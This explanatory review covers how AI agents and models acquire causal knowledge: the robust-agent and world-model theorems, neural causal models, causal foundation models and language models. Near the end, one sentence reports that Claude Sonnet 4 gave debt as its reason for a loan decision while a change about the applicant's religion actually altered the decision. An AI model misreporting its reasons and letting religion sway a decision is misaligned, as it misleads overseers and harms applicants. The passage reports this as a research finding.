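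Explanations can still make people much better at predicting an agent's actions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. With explanations from the paper's method, which uses a language model, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high as with no explanation or with either of two simpler kinds. People did about as well with these explanations as with ones written by human experts.

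The content of a counterfactual also seems to affect how well people understand a model. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared no explanation, feature-importance scores, and counterfactuals that give either a single alternative value or a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding compared with no explanation. This fits Woodward's view that a good explanation answers many what-if questions. For example, telling a rejected applicant what range of incomes would have been enough gives them the answer for every income in that range, not only for a single figure such as £45,000.

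## When training does produce causal knowledge

Madumal and colleagues had to draw the StarCraft agent's causal graph by hand, but some kinds of training do give a model causal knowledge, because they add something that observational data lack. Developers can require the model to cope with changed conditions, build a causal graph into it, pretrain it on simulated systems with known causes, or train it on text in which people describe causes.

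### Agents that adapt to change

In the fever example, 47% of people with a fever have the disease. Suppose an outbreak raises the share of sick people from 10% to 30%. Someone who knows that the disease causes the fever can keep the old fever rates, 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and calculate that 77% of people with a fever are now sick. They only have to update the share of sick people, while a model that stores how common fever is, and how common the disease is with and without it, has to update all three numbers. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) found that causal models adapt much faster when the intervention is on the cause.

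Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. The agent makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, and gets a reward that depends on the decision and the state of its environment. It adapts well if its regret, the amount by which its average reward falls short of the best possible, stays low. The changes are interventions that fix a variable or alter its value by a rule that ignores the other variables. Mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another otherwise, also count. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain, like a doctor who moves to a ward knowing that every patient there has had a certain treatment.

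If the agent has zero regret under all these changes, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the reward, including variables it never observes. If its regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate model that may lack the weakest arrows, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. As with the causal hierarchy theorem, the exceptions have measure zero.

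The proof works by finding where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent guesses whether a lamp is on or off and gets a point for a correct guess. A researcher who sees only the guesses wants to know whether a loose switch affects the lamp.

1. The researcher announces that the switch is down. The agent guesses "off", so the lamp is more likely to be off than on.
2. The researcher announces a mixture: with probability q the switch is down, and otherwise somebody has forced the lamp on. The agent guesses "off" when q is near 1 and "on" when it is near 0.
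3. The researcher varies q until the guess flips. If p is the chance that the lamp is off with the switch down, "off" is right with probability qp and "on" with probability 1 − qp. These are equal when p = 1/(2q).

A flip at q = 5/7 therefore means that p is 0.7. The researcher then repeats the procedure with the switch up, this time mixing in a lamp that is forced off. A flip at 5/9 means that the lamp is on 90% of the time and off 10%. Since moving the switch changes the probability that the lamp is off from 70% to 10%, the switch affects the lamp. These probabilities come from an example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025). They define the reward as "D AND Y", but their calculation fits a reward for a correct guess. Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect the reward, then move to the causes of those variables, and so on.

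The theorem applies only if no single decision is best under all conditions, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn. The decision also must not affect the reward by changing the environment, which rules out treatment decisions but can include diagnosis. The researcher must also know what the variables are and how the reward depends on them.

The theorem's most demanding assumption is low regret under changes to every variable. Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave no advantage on real data from new places and periods, but those data did not include every possible change, so the finding is compatible with the theorem.

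The theorem also does not show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data fit both X → Y and Y → X, a learner needs further assumptions to guarantee low regret under changes to X and Y, however many records it has. "Must have learned" means only that the agent's decisions carry enough information for someone to reconstruct a causal graph, not that the agent contains one and consults it.

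Richens and Everitt tried this reconstruction on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. The errors rose with the agent's regret, as expected. With a real agent, the reconstruction would explain the world, covering interventions but not counterfactuals. The same decisions are best for both drugs from the earlier example (Y = X xor U and Y = U) under every change to X and Y, so even a perfect agent's decisions would not reveal whether a drug had cured a particular patient.

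### Agents that act and plan

Most agents do change their environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the theorem to these agents, such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). They also identify conditions under which one robust agent's decisions are enough to work out the best policies for the other agents in the same environment.

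An agent that does not know which change has occurred has to infer it from experience. Suppose a junction looks the same in two buildings, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that does well in both must arrive at the junction with different memories. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for environments that require different actions in the same state. A researcher can decode how each environment works from the agent's memory only if that memory is also good enough to predict how well each action would serve a rich set of test goals.

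Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the agent's goals instead of its environment. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. When a researcher offers it two incompatible goals, its choice indicates which one it has a better chance of achieving. Enough of these choices reveal the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

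√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if an agent is at least half as successful as the best one at goals of up to 51 steps and P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.14. Even a mediocre agent therefore needs a fairly accurate model of its environment to carry out long plans. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need one. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

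They tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both assumptions, but the model a researcher can extract from an agent that randomizes is less accurate.

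A world model of this kind contains less causal knowledge than the 2024 theorem requires. It predicts the results of actions but generally does not determine how variables that change at the same time affect one another. An agent might know how each treatment will change a patient's disease and fever by tomorrow without knowing whether the disease causes the fever or the fever causes the disease.

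Madumal and colleagues could not have used this theorem to replace their hand-drawn graph, because their agent had only one goal. With a more general agent, researchers could work out the effects of its actions by offering it choices. They still would not learn why it acts as it does, because Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

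### A causal graph built into the network

The neural causal models of Xia and colleagues can start from a user-supplied causal graph. Each variable's network then receives only that variable's direct causes in the graph and some random numbers. If the graph allows for a hidden common cause of two variables, their networks share a random number. Training adjusts the networks until they generate data like the observational records, but it cannot add an arrow that the graph leaves out.

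To find the probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 1), the method trains two versions of the model to fit the graph and the records, one maximizing this probability and the other minimizing it. If both versions give the same value, the probability is identifiable and the method returns it. Otherwise, it returns no answer.

In the earlier coin example, X and Y were always equal. If the graph has an arrow from X to Y and no common cause, both versions give a probability of 1. If the graph also allows a common cause, one version gives 1 and the other 1/2, so the method gives no answer. Xia and colleagues proved that, for variables with finitely many values and graphs without loops, the method answers a question about an intervention exactly when the graph and the data determine the answer. The proof assumes perfect training and unlimited data, so in practice someone has to decide how close the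 two versions' results must be to count as agreeing.

The result is easy to turn into an explanation of the world because each network stands for a named variable, so a user can set one variable and see how the others respond. However, the weights inside the networks are not evidence about real mechanisms, since many different equations give the same answers. The method also cannot detect every mistake in the graph. If one coin toss decided both X and Y but the user's graph had only an arrow from X to Y, the method would return the wrong answer with no sign of the error.

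### Pretraining on simulated causes

To estimate a treatment's effect from observational data, an analyst usually has to propose a causal structure, choose a statistical method that suits it, and fit that method to the data. Causal foundation models replace most of this work with a neural network that developers train only once. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe the training, which repeats four steps many times:

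1. Generate a random structural causal model and pick one variable as the treatment and another as the outcome.
2. Use the model to produce a table of observational data.
3. Set the treatment from outside and record what happens to the outcome.
4. Show the network only the observational table, have it predict the result of the intervention, and adjust its weights.

The training data must be simulated because real records never show what would have happened to the same person under a different treatment. Once trained, the network takes a table that was not in its training data and estimates the treatment's effect on everyone or on people with particular features. It also returns a probability distribution that shows how uncertain the estimate is.

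Stith and colleagues compared the first three openly available models, CausalPFN, Do-PFN and CausalFM, with established methods. They used two datasets based on a study of a job-training programme, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the true effects. Among the established methods, the T-learner fits separate models to treated and untreated people and compares their predictions, while inverse probability weighting gives more weight to people who were unlikely to get the treatment they got. The errors below are percentages of the true average effect.

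| Method | Error on first dataset | Error on second dataset | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| T-learner | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Inverse probability weighting | 15% | 8% | Not reported |

CausalPFN did nearly as well as the best established methods, without any training on these data. Stith and colleagues, who also develop such models, describe the other two as still competitive with some of the older methods. But both models estimated effects close to zero, so an analyst who trusted them would have concluded that the programme hardly worked. The difference in running time depends partly on the researchers' choice to allow 15 minutes for tuning each component of the older methods.

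The estimates depend on which systems the developers simulated. CausalPFN trained only on systems in which the recorded features account for every common cause of the treatment and the outcome. The test data met this condition by design, but hospital records might not. If doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care and the records omit how sick they were, CausalPFN will wrongly attribute some of the deaths to intensive care, and more records will not correct the error. Do-PFN's simulations include hidden common causes so that it can report more uncertainty when the data are not enough to determine the effect.

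Records can also lack the cases needed to estimate an effect. In the simplified pneumonia example, no asthmatic patients stayed at home. A causal foundation model would still estimate their risk at home, but it would be extrapolating from other patients and from its simulations.

Stith and colleagues report that in one later study, some models gave biased estimates of average effects, apparently because their simulations contained too little confounding. They also cite a study that found signs that CausalPFN's uncertainty ranges are too narrow, though the model may not have been calibrated first. Nobody has yet published a study of what makes a good set of simulations for these models.

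An effect estimate can be used directly in an explanation of the world, such as "the programme raised people's earnings". It is an average, even when it covers only people with the same recorded features, and it does not describe the mechanism. Some newer models return more. CCPFN, which Stith and others developed, estimates the outcome at every level of a treatment, so researchers can use it to answer a range of Woodward's what-if questions. TabPFN-CFM estimates the causal graph as well as the effects, and it can use a known graph to improve its estimates. To understand why one of these networks returned a particular number, researchers need a separate explanation of the model.

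### Causal knowledge from text

People write about experiments and mechanisms, so text contains causal knowledge that patient records lack. Medical writing, for example, reports the results of people's interventions, so a language model trained on it can learn that aspirin lowers a fever without curing the infection, and does not have to infer this from patient records.

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether language models reason about causes or only repeat causal statements. Kıcıman and colleagues reported record accuracy on tests of causal reasoning. Zečević and colleagues called the models "causal parrots", which may talk about causality without being causal. A year later, Richens and Everitt wrote that the question was still under debate.

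A model trained on text saying that smoking causes cancer will answer a question about smoking correctly whether it reasons or repeats the text, so high scores alone cannot show which it is doing. Questions about invented systems are a better test. If a question describes a new machine and asks what would happen if somebody removed a part, the answer cannot have been in the training text. Researchers could run a stricter test, based on the 2024 theorem, by varying the conditions in many ways and checking whether the model's decisions remain good. A model that passed for every change would have to have learned the machine's causal structure.

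Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found that the network's internal values represented the state of the board. When they edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even for positions unlike any in the training data. Memorized sequences of moves would not explain this. But a few exact rules determine every legal move in Othello, while writing about medicine contains errors and disagreements that a model can also learn.

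Language models have improved so much since 2023 that the old scores are of little use for judging current models. Many models in 2026 also work as agents that can change a program, run it and observe the result. They can therefore learn from their own interventions, which a model that only repeated other people's statements could not do.

Causal knowledge is easier to extract from a language model than from any other kind of model, because users can simply ask for it. Researchers already use language models to supply causal graphs for other methods. Reddy and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-3.5 to confirm the arrows in their graph of cars' fuel consumption. The answers still need checking against evidence about the world, and they may not describe what produced the model's own decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 cited debt as the reason for a loan decision, but changing only a sentence about the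 applicant's religion changed the decision.

### From causal inference to scientific explanation

In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman argues that opaque models can provide scientific explanations if researchers use them for causal inference, although some philosophers doubt that such models can do so at all. Buijsman reasons that, on accounts of explanation like Woodward's, a model that identifies real causes helps to provide a scientific explanation even if nobody can follow its internal computation.

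Buijsman divides causal inference into two steps, finding the causal graph and estimating the strength of its arrows, and argues that neural networks can do both. One way to find the graph is to use a classifier to test whether two variables, X and Y, are unrelated once Z is known. Researchers create artificial records in which this is true and train the classifier to distinguish them from the real ones. If the classifier can't tell them apart, X and Y are probably unrelated given Z. Such tests usually can't determine the direction of every arrow.

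Other methods always return a complete graph, but it may be wrong. One such method trains many networks to generate artificial data, each restricted to the arrows of a different candidate graph. It then selects the graph whose data a second network is least able to distinguish from the real records. In 100 runs on the same dataset, this method found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It included one false arrow in 95 of the runs, so even a consistent result can be wrong. Every causal conclusion from observational data depends on some untested causal assumption, as Buijsman concedes, so an explanation based on that conclusion may be wrong if the assumption is false.

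Models that scientists build only for prediction, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, are a harder case. Researchers have developed techniques for extracting structural equations from them, but Buijsman expects the equations to be wrong in many cases, because they will often mishandle confounders and variables that are effects of both the treatment and the outcome. Predictive models also tend to violate physical laws such as the conservation of energy, which leads to incorrect graphs. Buijsman warns that "predictive accuracy is no guarantee for good explanations", and therefore treats the extracted equations as a starting point for research.

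Richens and Everitt are more optimistic, arguing that researchers can always extract a causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust system. They also cite a finding that AlphaFold's accurate predictions had not improved understanding of the underlying biochemistry. This finding is compatible with their claim because their theorem requires a system to make good decisions under interventions on every relevant variable, and predicting the shapes of natural proteins does not test that ability.
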